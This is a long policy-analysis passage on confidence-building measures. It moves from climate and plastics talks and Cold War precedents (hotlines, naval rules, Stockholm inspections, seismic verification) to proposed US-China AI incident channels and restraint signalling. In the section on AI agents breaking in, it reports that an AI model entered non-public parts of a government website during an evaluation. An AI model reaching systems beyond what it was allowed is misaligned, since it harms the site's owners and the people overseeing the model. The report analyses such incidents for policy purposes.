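The most recent climate conference, COP31 in Antalya, ended on 22 November 2026 without the political statement its organisers wanted. Turkey hosted and Australia ran the negotiations, a split that Carbon Pulse's *COP30* (2025) called unprecedented. In Dubai in 2023, governments had called for "transitioning away" from fossil fuels. allAfrica's *How Did the COP31 Climate Agreement Fall Apart* (2026) reported that Saudi Arabia and Russia blocked any mention of fossil fuels in Antalya, so Turkey and Australia proposed an "Antalya pact" that promoted electrification instead. The EU, Britain, Panama and several island states rejected it. A last-minute proposal with an indirect reference to a phase-out satisfied nobody. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister in charge, blamed "unbridgeable red lines", according to The New Indian Express' *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end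 to COP31* (2026).

The organisers had made mistakes. Chatterjee and Kung, who write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group close to developing-country negotiators, report that no texts appeared between Thursday and the early hours of Sunday, and that several groups were not consulted in that time. But many of the developing countries that made these complaints were prepared to adopt the pact, and the governments that refused it objected to its content. Monheim himself accepts that even a perfect process cannot persuade states to act against their interests.

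The damage was limited because the conference did not need a pact. Delegates adopted many separate decisions in the closing session, as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) notes, and around 80 countries signed the electrification target outside the formal talks.

### The plastics talks

Governments negotiating a treaty on plastic pollution have a similar dispute. About 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth of plastic production. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit on production and would rather improve waste management. The talks began in 2022 and were supposed to finish in 2024.

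At the plastics treaty talks in Geneva in August 2025, the chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, issued two texts in the last days of the session. Neither won much support. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that some delegates called the texts "imbalanced" and the way he had produced them "untransparent". The meeting ended without deciding which document to use next, according to IISD's *Compromise eludes negotiators leaving plastic treaty in the balance*.

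Vayas resigned, and the post was empty for four months. In February 2026 delegates failed to choose a successor by acclamation. According to IISD, they then elected Julio Cordano of Chile in a secret ballot that took two rounds. He would draft a treaty that governments are unwilling to vote on. Argentina regretted the lack of consensus and asked that nobody treat the vote as a precedent.

Cordano promised transparency and predictability. He spent the year holding informal meetings with heads of delegation, some of which were closed to observers. Eco-Business' *As plastic talks move behind closed doors, observers worry* reported that some supporters of a strong treaty felt excluded. Cordano's latest paper, which he calls an "aid to negotiations", offers alternative wordings for delegates to accept or strike out. It avoids Vayas's mistake of asking them to decide on a text they have barely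 read.

A list of options can be partisan too. Cordano added an article on the treaty's scope, with language that delegates could use to exclude plastic production, or just production levels, from the treaty. An environmental campaigner quoted in KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* said that the paper "reads like the U.S. and Saudi wish list". Cordano answered that everybody must be able to accept the treaty in the end. Offering the exclusion as an option shows the oil producers that he heard them, which may help to keep them in the talks, but it also gives them a text to defend.

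Heads of delegation will meet again in January, and formal negotiations will resume in Nairobi in March 2027, according to Ocean Conservancy's *A Gut Punch*. CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026) reported that in October Cordano thought a deal was possible there. The EU has said it cannot accept a treaty that deals only with waste, and the United States still opposes any limit on production.

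## Confidence-building measures between military rivals

Governments that cannot agree to limit their forces can sometimes agree to warn each other about military activity. From 1973 to 1989, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact failed to negotiate cuts to their armies in central Europe. In the same years, they agreed to announce large exercises and later to let each other's officers inspect them.

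Military confidence-building measures fall roughly into four types. Communication measures, such as hotlines, let governments explain their actions quickly. Notification means announcing a military activity before it starts, and observation means letting foreign officers watch it. Constraints limit how a state uses its forces, for example by forbidding very large exercises at short notice.

A constraint, such as a duty to announce exercises, lets a state keep every soldier and tank, whereas a limit on capability, such as a ceiling on tanks, might force it to scrap some. Inspectors can build confidence by checking that an exercise is as large as its organisers announced, or verify a limit by counting tanks. Governments have disagreed about where to draw this distinction. NATO's *Draft Study on Confidence Building Measures* (1979) records that the allies deliberately left restrictions on military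 activity out of their first proposals, and that the Warsaw Pact never accepted the distinction.

Suppose a country sees its neighbour mass troops near the border 100 times, and that 99 of these are exercises and one is an attack. Without announcements, each has a 1 per cent chance of being the attack. Now suppose the neighbour announces 95 of the exercises, and would keep quiet about an attack to preserve surprise. The country can relax about those 95, but each of the other five has a 20 per cent chance of being the attack. If the neighbour instead announces the attack as an exercise, the attack is one of 96 announced events that the country isn't worrying about. Notifying rivals of exercises is therefore much more useful when someone can inspect them on site.

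### A hotline, and rules for ships

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's most important messages. The following June, the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct line. It connected teleprinters rather than telephones, which gave translators time to work and left less room for misunderstanding. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were not joining the war.

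In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships harassed each other at close range. In May 1967 the US destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In the Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972, both navies promised to avoid collisions, stay out of each other's formations and keep surveillance ships at a safe distance.

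Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the speed of the talks to the naval staffs who conducted them. They settled the practical questions in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention. The two navies then met regularly to review complaints, even when relations worsened in the 1980s. Both wanted to avoid losing ships and crews by accident, so neither had to trust the other's intentions.

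The rules could do little to prevent deliberate acts. In February 1988, Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to be there. In April 2016, two Russian attack aircraft flew low past an American destroyer in the Baltic, although the U.S. Naval Institute noted that Russian officials hinted around that time that they wanted to update the agreement. American and Russian delegations had celebrated its fortieth anniversary together in 2012. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022) explains that they did not do so again ten years later because Russian troops were in Ukraine.

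### From Helsinki to Stockholm

Thirty-five states, including the United States, Canada and every European country except Albania, signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975. It was the concluding document of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, which had opened two years earlier. The Soviet Union had long wanted a conference that would confirm Europe's post-war borders. According to an American briefing paper in the Gerald R. Ford Library, the smaller European countries urged the adoption of measures on military exercises.

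The Final Act put the measures on a "voluntary basis", and the two alliances treated them differently. According to NATO, both had announced all their exercises above the threshold by early 1979, 13 by NATO members and nine by Warsaw Pact members. NATO members had also announced 15 smaller exercises, and Hungary had announced two, one a day ahead and the other on the day. Warsaw Pact hosts often gave observers only a few hours and showed them staged demonstrations instead of the real exercise. NATO's officials thought it was too early to say whether the measures had increased confidence. In 1981, during a political crisis in Poland, the Soviet Union held an exercise of about 100,000 troops and left the number out of its notice.

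A new conference on these measures opened in Stockholm in January 1984. The table compares the terms agreed there with the Helsinki terms, as set out in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of exercises | 21 days | 42 days |
| Size that required notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
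| Observers | Host decided whether to invite them | Host had to invite every state from 17,000 troops |
| Soviet territory covered | 250 kilometres from the border | As far as the Ural Mountains |
| Very large exercises | No restriction | Above 40,000 troops only if announced the year before, and above 75,000 only if announced two years before |
| Inspection | None | Host could not refuse, up to three a year |

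The talks started badly because NATO wanted concrete measures, while the Soviet Union wanted declarations, such as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. *Lessons Learned from the Process towards CSBMs and Disarmament in Europe* (Lundin, 2019) retells a story from the memoir of Oleg Grinevsky, the chief Soviet negotiator. When Grinevsky argued for more openness, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, unfolded a map of recent manoeuvres that showed Warsaw Pact armies invading West Germany behind nuclear strikes. Ogarkov said this was why he could not accept notification or any other form of transparency. The Americans also had secrets to protect, and refused to give notice of naval movements.

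Gorbachev overruled the military leadership. In June 1986 he invited Grinevsky to a Politburo meeting and backed him on inspection against Ogarkov's successor, Sergei Akhromeyev. Akhromeyev then had to travel to Stockholm in August and announce the concession himself. It was the first time the Soviet Union had agreed in an East-West accord to inspections of military activity on its territory.

Under the final terms, up to four inspectors could enter a country within 36 hours of asking and spend 48 hours in the area they had named. The host could not delay them by disputing their reasons, though it could keep them out of military installations, ships and vehicles. The Soviet side wanted to cap how many inspections each country had to accept, while NATO wanted to cap how many each country could request. With one request per country, NATO's 16 members could have made 16 inspections a year and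 the Warsaw Pact's seven members only seven. The final terms capped the inspections each country had to accept, as the Soviet side wanted, but NATO got a cap of three instead of one or two.

NATO wanted notice of exercises involving at least 6,000 troops, the Soviet bloc offered a threshold of 20,000, and they settled exactly halfway, at 13,000. NATO's military advisers did not think the higher figure would matter much, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Europe Security Pact Approved*.

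The agreement bound governments politically but not legally, and it specified no penalty for violations. At a congressional hearing, a senator asked the chief American negotiator, Robert Barry, what would happen if inspectors proved a violation. Barry said he supposed that other obligations under the agreement would be "in abeyance" (Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, 1986).

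### What the neutral states brokered

According to Lundin, Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland did most of the mediating in Stockholm. Lundin was a young diplomat in the Swedish foreign ministry at the time, so he may have noticed his own side's efforts more than others would. The four countries also had their own interests to protect, because their armed forces worried that the new rules would hamper defensive preparations. Switzerland had already refused to announce its smaller exercises.

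They were most useful in getting the talks started. In late 1983 the Soviet Union walked out of negotiations on nuclear missiles in Europe, and other arms talks stopped too. Kosaka's *Overcoming the Second Cold War* uses British, French and American archives to show how governments made sure this conference went ahead. France persuaded its allies to send foreign ministers to the opening, while Sweden and Finland lobbied Moscow. As a result, the American and Soviet foreign ministers met in Stockholm and agreed to resume the talks on armies in central Europe.

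Finland then helped break a procedural deadlock. Western governments had offered to discuss the Soviet proposal on not using force if Moscow would discuss concrete measures. In December 1984, after months of Finnish and Swedish effort, delegates agreed to set up two working groups covering both subjects, so neither side had to accept the other's agenda to start work on its own.

The neutral and non-aligned states had less success with the wording. In November 1985 they proposed a passage on the non-use of force that borrowed language from the Helsinki Final Act, a later conference in Madrid and UN agreements, according to a British minister's statement to parliament (Hansard, 1986). Borrowed wording is harder to reject because governments have already accepted it elsewhere. But Kosaka found that the group's compromise proposals that year did not become the basis for further talks. The Americans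 and Soviets had worked out an outline between themselves. When their relations cooled again in 1986, Britain and West Germany wrote the compromise package that NATO adopted and gave to Moscow. These two NATO members did more of the final drafting than the neutral go-betweens.

NATO and the Soviet Union disagreed over whose aircraft inspectors should use. The Soviet Union insisted on the host country's aircraft, so that inspectors could not use their own for spying. NATO feared that a host might supply defective aircraft and suggested using ones from neutral states, but the Soviet side refused. West Germany ended the dispute with a deliberately vague clause, under which the host and the inspecting country would choose the aircraft "by mutual agreement".

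The 1962 memorandum on nuclear tests also contained a vague clause, but that clause did not lead to an agreement. At the time, the two sides disagreed about whether to allow inspectors at all. By September 1986 they had agreed to allow them, and only the choice of aircraft remained unclear.

### Seismologists as diplomats

Technical cooperation is a separate type of confidence-building, in which scientists from rival countries build and test instruments together so that their governments know what they could detect if they agreed on a limit. Seismologists did this for the detection of nuclear tests over two decades.

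In July 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientific experts from both blocs and from neutral countries to design a worldwide seismic network. Governments asked the group how a network could work, but not whether it would be good enough to verify a test ban. The group therefore avoided the dispute that had wrecked the scientists' meeting of 1959, where the experts had to argue about how much risk was acceptable.

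The group ran three global tests. In 1984, stations in 37 countries measured the arrival times and strength of seismic waves and exchanged the figures over the World Meteorological Organization's telegraph network. In 1991 they also exchanged full recordings, which four data centres tried to reconcile, but the work was slow and laborious. For the third test, which began full operation in January 1995, a single centre received much of the data as it came in. The 1996 test ban treaty adopted this design. Ringdal (1996) largely credits the group with making seismic monitoring the most advanced way of detecting nuclear explosions by the mid-1990s.

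By the late 1960s seismologists could already identify underground explosions about as well as the United States had demanded in 1963, yet governments waited almost 30 more years to agree on a ban. Poor detection was therefore not what had been holding it up. When governments finally wanted a treaty, the group's work saved them from spending years designing its detection network.

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, tried to make governments want a nuclear test ban sooner. On 28 May 1986 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three seismic stations near each country's main test site. By July American scientists had instruments running near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) predicted that permanent stations there would detect explosions as small as a few tons of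 TNT, far below the legal limit of 150,000 tons for a test. In September 1987 the American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions to measure how sensitive the stations were.

The NRDC described itself as an "honest broker", but it had designed the project to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, which the Reagan administration did not want. The administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the American sites only if they also watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of the measuring device it preferred. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted for the first time to cut off money for all but the smallest tests, partly because moderate members saw the project's stations as a sign that Soviet attitudes to verification had changed. The provision was dropped in negotiations with the Senate, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland.

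Differences in geology caused some of the mistrust. The United States suspected that the Soviet Union was exceeding the 150-kiloton limit in a treaty that both had signed in 1974 but not ratified. American analysts had learned to estimate the size of an explosion from tests in Nevada, where warm rock weakens seismic waves more than the hard, cold rock at Semipalatinsk does. If the seismic magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in explosive power, and the same explosion measures 0.35 higher at Semipalatinsk, a test at the 150-kiloton limit there would look like one of about 440 kilotons to anyone who used the Nevada formula.

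In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and they calculated the size of the blast from how fast the cable shortened. Scientists could then compare this direct measurement with the seismic readings. In 1990 the two governments agreed on new verification rules, and the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty took effect that December.

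Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*, argue that the scientists' earlier work had shown the American accusations to be mistaken and restarted stalled talks. Both wrote from the Moscow institute that had supplied the Soviet seismologists, and their claim is hard to test because Gorbachev was making concessions on many subjects at once. The experiment more clearly affected the treaty by giving each government a measuring method that it had tried on the other's territory. But the treaty still allowed explosions about ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, so the scientists who wanted a complete ban had helped to rescue a much weaker agreement.

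### Measures that failed

The United States and China have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, tried to use it. The Chinese military did not connect the call. China's defence ministry later said that the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

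Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, thinks the same could happen to a hotline for AI incidents. The equipment worked in 2023, but the Americans wanted the line for moments when relations were at their worst, while China treated answering as a sign of goodwill that it could withhold. China has treated whole dialogues the same way. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, it suspended talks on military affairs, law enforcement and the climate.

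A pledge made in September 2015 failed for a different reason. During Xi's state visit to Washington, he and President Barack Obama each promised that his government would not steal business secrets by computer to give its companies a competitive advantage. Spying for national security remained acceptable, so an investigator who traced a theft would also have had to prove the motive, and Kimmel points out that neither government trusts the other to judge intent.

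In 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that Chinese break-ins at companies had fallen steeply since mid-2014. The pledge may have prolonged this fall but could not have started it, because Xi's visit came more than a year after the fall began. FireEye thought that reforms in the Chinese military and American threats had contributed. By late 2018 American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking the pledge.

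In Europe the measures lasted much longer. Governments built on the Stockholm terms through the 1990s in a series of agreements called the Vienna Documents, and a separate 1990 treaty limited tanks and other heavy weapons. Russia suspended its participation in that treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023. The United States left a treaty on observation flights in 2020, and Russia left it in 2021. Lundin had already observed in 2019 that several of the key agreements were no longer in force.

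Russia also found ways around the rules it still formally accepted. The Stockholm agreement did not require advance notice of exercises that came as a surprise to the troops taking part, partly because Western governments wanted to hold such exercises. The Vienna Documents kept the exemption. In February 2014, as Russian soldiers were seizing Crimea, President Vladimir Putin ordered a surprise exercise of 150,000 troops near Ukraine. In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced an exercise of 12,700 troops, just below the 13,000 that would have required them to invite observers. Western governments believed the true number was far higher.

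In February 2022 Ukraine used a Vienna Document procedure to ask Russia why it was massing troops on the border. Russia did not answer, and invaded within two weeks. The procedure could not stop a government that had decided on war. Russia's failure to answer was still a warning, like the unannounced troop concentrations in the example above, though American satellites had already provided a clearer one.

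### Cause or symptom?

These measures might create trust, or governments might adopt them only after relations have improved for other reasons. The Helsinki measures are evidence against the idea that notification alone creates much trust. Both alliances followed the basic rule, yet within five years the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and relations had worsened. Lundin suggests that an agreement on inspections can result from change rather than start it. The Soviet Union accepted inspections in 1986 because it had a new leader, Gorbachev, who then accepted much more intrusive ones in the 1987 missile treaty. The first decision may have made the second easier, but Gorbachev's change of policy could explain both.

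Kosaka makes the best case for the other view, based more on the talks than on the measures. When the Stockholm conference opened, East-West relations were at their worst in 20 years and Gorbachev was not yet in power. The conference gave the American and Soviet foreign ministers a reason to meet, and Kosaka thinks the tension might otherwise have lasted months longer. This claim is modest and believable, but it does not show that the conference changed what either side wanted.

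The two readings are partly compatible. A government whose intentions have improved can accept a measure that an aggressive government would probably refuse, and its acceptance then gives its rival a reason to trust it. Suppose a state thinks its rival is equally likely to be peaceful or aggressive. The state learns almost nothing if the rival accepts a hotline, because almost any rival would. But if a peaceful rival would accept inspections eight times out of ten and an aggressive one only twice, the state should raise its estimate that the rival is peaceful from 50 to 80 per cent when the rival accepts them.

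This reasoning implies that inspections can achieve little while intentions stay hostile, but communication lines and safety rules can be useful even then. The hotline followed a crisis that had frightened both leaders, and the naval agreement followed a series of collisions. Both needed only a shared fear of accidents and officials who would receive the messages, so they did not depend on good relations.

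## Confidence-building measures for frontier AI

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, their first confidence-building measure for frontier AI. Like the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, they had accidents in mind. They have published very little about how the channel will work.

### The incident channel so far

Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes the proposed system as covering incidents that threaten national security. Within a week the two presidents had agreed to a channel, but the published terms did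 not specify how serious an incident must be to fall under it.

Bessent said in November that the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition, Bessent says* (2026). The governments may soon have two lines for this purpose, because in September they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, the Associated Press reported. Neither government has explained which line an official should use if a military AI system malfunctions. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that they also have not said what a government should do once it receives an alert.

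The most detailed public design is Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. It defines an incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate. The paper would also leave to other channels any attack that can clearly be attributed to a state.

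Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run the channel, because China tends to cut military contacts first when relations sour. The existing defence telephone link also needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which is too slow for a fast-moving AI agent. On the American side, they suggest the State Department, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests companies' models before release. A diplomat alone could pass on a message but might not understand it. The Chinese counterparts would be the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator.

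Under this design, reporting an incident would be voluntary, which makes the channel easier to accept, but a duty to answer matters more than a duty to report. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days. When a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in 2016, its crew acknowledged the American radio messages and then ignored them, according to War on the Rocks. However, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) cites reports that the defence link helped to reassure Chinese commanders in 2020, when they feared an American attack.

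A duty to answer could require little of each side. Each might promise that a named duty officer will acknowledge any message within an hour and pass any technical question to an engineer within six hours. No leader would have to take a call, so staying silent would be less useful as a way of showing displeasure. With regular drills, the two sides would discover an unanswered line before an emergency. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has suggested joint or parallel exercises on AI scenarios, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

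Elmgren's institute has also proposed a standing body to run such a channel. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose that it write shared definitions, exchange routine information, set notification procedures and review incidents. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss encounters at sea. The precedent is useful but fragile, since China also cancelled those meetings after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and resumed them only in 2024.

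### If an AI agent breaks in

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website. EconoTimes reported that the company found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. A similar incident could have involved a Chinese provincial health database.

The US government could not send a warning until the company noticed the break-in and reported it, and Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that systems for reporting AI incidents are underdeveloped in both countries. American officials would then have to decide whether the event qualified. Under Elmgren and Koh's definition it probably would not, because nobody was in danger and the response would be small. Yet Chinese investigators who found an American AI system inside a government database might well suspect espionage. A threshold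 that excludes trivial events would therefore also exclude this case, which badly needs explaining, unless the channel had a lower tier for routine exchanges, which Elmgren and Koh also want.

A warning that an intrusion was accidental is far more convincing if it comes before the other side has noticed the intrusion. Suppose Chinese officials think an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or a deliberate American operation. If they find it first and then ask, the Americans might call it an accident in 90 per cent of real accidents and 60 per cent of operations, so that answer raises the probability of an accident only from 50 to 60 per cent. Now suppose the Americans send a warning before anyone in China has noticed. They might do this in 60 per cent of accidents but in perhaps 2 per cent of operations, since the warning would expose an operation China had not detected. The probability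 of an accident then rises to about 97 per cent.

The warning should include when the agent entered, whether it is still running and how to shut it out. Identifying the software flaw the agent used would help most, but American intelligence agencies might want to keep that flaw secret for their own use, and the company might fear being sued or prosecuted. Officials on both sides would need to agree in advance how much a warning must contain.

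Elmgren and Koh's exclusion of state attacks is also a problem here, because in the first hours nobody in Beijing would know whether a state was responsible, and the purpose of the call would be to find out. The exclusion makes more sense as a reason to close a case once a state is found responsible than as a test for opening one.

The channel would work differently if the agent ran on a Chinese model. Chinese developers publish most of their models for anyone to download, so a criminal in a third country could use one to attack an American hospital without the developer or the Chinese government knowing. The government would then have nothing to report, but it could still answer an American question about the model's known weaknesses. This is another reason to care more about answers to questions than about reports.

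### Shared assessments of the risks

Besides setting up an incident channel for use after something has gone wrong, governments can try to agree beforehand on what might go wrong. The best-known attempt is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 100 experts wrote the first edition, published in January 2025, with advisers nominated by some 30 countries, including the United States and China. The report summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what harm it might cause, and makes no policy recommendations.

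Chinese analysts use the report. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an established foreign policy think tank, cited it as evidence that AI capabilities are advancing fast and that managing their risks is now a global problem. But a shared assessment helps negotiators only if both governments back it, and the United States, which had supported the first edition, did not support the second in February 2026.

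The Singapore Consensus has the narrower purpose of setting priorities for research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. More than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries agreed on these priorities at a meeting in Singapore in April 2025. The participants, who included people from leading American companies and Chinese universities, argued that even competitors have reason to share some safety research. Governments can learn from such an agenda which questions scientists on both sides consider worth studying, but not how dangerous a particular model is.

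With these two documents, AI researchers have agreed on a vocabulary and a list of open problems. This is closer to where the ozone talks stood in 1985 than to what the modellers achieved at Würzburg.

### Exchanging test results and lists of data centres

Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* separates measures that make a military AI crisis less likely from those that limit the damage if one happens. The incident channel would limit the damage. To make a crisis less likely, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* proposes that the United States and China each test any AI system that supports nuclear, military or crisis decisions before using it. Testers would check whether the system tends to recommend escalation, treats some countries differently, invents facts when information is scarce or gives way to manipulative prompts. Neither government would have to share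 a model, its code or any secret data.

The United States and China could exchange methods for testing military AI more easily than they could exchange the results. If American testers found that a military model became aggressive under certain prompts, telling China would reveal how to provoke the model. Reporting a good result would prove little, because China could not confirm that the tested model was the one in service. Sharing only a list of tests avoids both problems, and each side might use the tests to improve its own systems.

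Governments could also tell each other where their large data centres are. In "Plan A", a scenario for a US-China deal that Kimmel considers unrealistic, the two countries declare their computing power and pause training by 2029. Ruhl suggests the smaller step of announcing major training runs in advance, much as a 1971 American-Soviet agreement required notice of some missile launches.

India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every 1 January since 1992, including in 2026, months after they fought each other. They do so under an agreement not to attack the installations. That promise is important because a list of valuable sites can also be used to choose targets. An exchange of data-centre locations would probably need a similar promise that also covered cyber sabotage.

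Such a list also lets each side test the other's honesty. Suppose the United States has already found 30 large Chinese data centres from satellite images and power records, and all 30 appear on China's list. If China had left out a tenth of its sites at random, the chance that all 30 would be listed is only 4 per cent. But a government hiding a site would choose one it thought nobody had found, so a list that passes this test may still be incomplete, and inspectors and intelligence agencies would have to look for any missing sites.

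### How a state could show that it is holding back

A list of data centres does not show how a government means to use them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider an extreme version of this problem, in which other states come to believe that American AI will soon let the United States dominate them completely. Those states might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince them that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival. By restraint they mean not using the advantage in this way, rather than building AI more slowly.

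A state can easily make a promise it doesn't intend to keep, so signals that expose it to a loss are more credible. These signals differ in when the state bears the loss and whether the loss depends on its later conduct.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad |
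| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Reducible | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets held in escrow |

The first two work badly here, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose avoiding an attack is worth 50 to a peaceful United States and 250 to an aggressive one, which would survive to gain another 200 by exploiting its lead. Both would pay a sunk cost of 40, so a rival would learn nothing from the payment. If the cost were 60, only the aggressive one would pay, so paying would be a sign of bad intentions.

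A refundable deposit works better. If the United States placed assets worth 220 with a third party and would lose them by breaking its promise, even an aggressive government would do better to keep it. But the deposit must be worth more than the gain from breaking the promise. If AI made domination worth 2,000, a deposit of 220 would no longer be a deterrent. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, and it weakens public pledges even more, because American voters might not punish a president who made the country stronger by breaking a promise to a rival. The third party would also have to be somewhere a dominant United States could not reach, and it's hard to think of such a place.

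Intentions can change as well. A rival might trust one president but not the next, as Iran had reason to after 2018, or might expect a government to become more aggressive as it gains power. Patell and Guest think regular diplomacy can help a little, because each meeting gives the other side new evidence about what the current government wants.

The strongest reassurance would be to make domination impossible. American developers could, for example, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and train the models to refuse requests that violate it. Patell and Guest acknowledge that nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably, and that anyone who holds the model's file can cheaply retrain it to comply. They add that rivals would also need to know that there was no secret model without the restriction.

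The measures probably fail in the hardest case, where rivals are sure that the United States will gain overwhelming power and wants to use it against them. Patell and Guest's better argument is that rivals are unlikely to be that certain. China might see a 50 per cent chance that domination is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get there first, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then attack. If China treated these chances as independent, it would put the chance of all three at 12.5 per cent. Measures that halved only the last chance would reduce the total to about 6 per cent. That might be enough to make a preventive war look foolish, even if no single measure had been convincing.

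The paper is about how the leader can reassure others, so it is less useful to a government that mainly wants the leader to slow down. Its logic still applies to smaller promises. For example, a state that wanted to prove it was keeping to a cap on training compute would do better to put something valuable at risk than to spend heavily on gestures.

### Unofficial talks, and a poll of 13 people

Many of these ideas began in track two dialogues. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, counts 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run one on AI and security since 2019. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in 2023 and bring together senior scientists, including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. The participants proposed red lines in Beijing in March 2024, including that no AI system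 should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

More recent proposals are closer to what officials discuss. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a dialogue in which US and Chinese experts warned that an AI system interfering with nuclear command networks could leave a government minutes to decide whether it was under attack. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports that they suggested keeping AI away from nuclear systems, requiring human control over serious cyberattacks and opening a hotline for autonomous AI. The two countries' presidents agreed to an incident channel about a week later. Bessent was already working on one, so the experts may have influenced the officials or may have known what they were planning.

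People who join such dialogues tend to believe in them, and Kimmel's poll of September 2026 allows a rare comparison of their views with those of people who have negotiated for a government. Seven former American officials and six people from track two or AI safety rated 12 possible topics for an AI safety dialogue. The former officials had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. Each respondent scored every topic from 1 to 5 on its value and on the chance that government talks could make real progress on it.

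The former officials rated only two topics above 50 per cent for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which the two governments had already made a statement. The other was using new AI models to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The track-two group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics were AI's possible help with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; biosecurity controls on models; the danger from non-state actors; and nuclear risk.

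Thirteen people are too few to support firm conclusions. If the seven officials' scores for a topic had a standard deviation of one point, the 95 per cent margin around their average would be about 0.9 points either way, nearly half of the scale. A topic just above the midpoint could easily have fallen below it with seven different officials. To tell the two groups apart on a single topic, their averages would have to differ by about 1.2 points. Even these margins assume random samples, but Kimmel found participants through professional contacts and referrals. The first group also included no Chinese officials, who would have half the say in whether talks succeed.

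The gap between the groups is still believable, because it fits their experience. The former officials had watched Chinese and American governments break off talks over unrelated disputes. That may have made them realistic, or slow to notice that AI has changed what both governments fear. The poll results fit either explanation.

### Talk, bargain or stall

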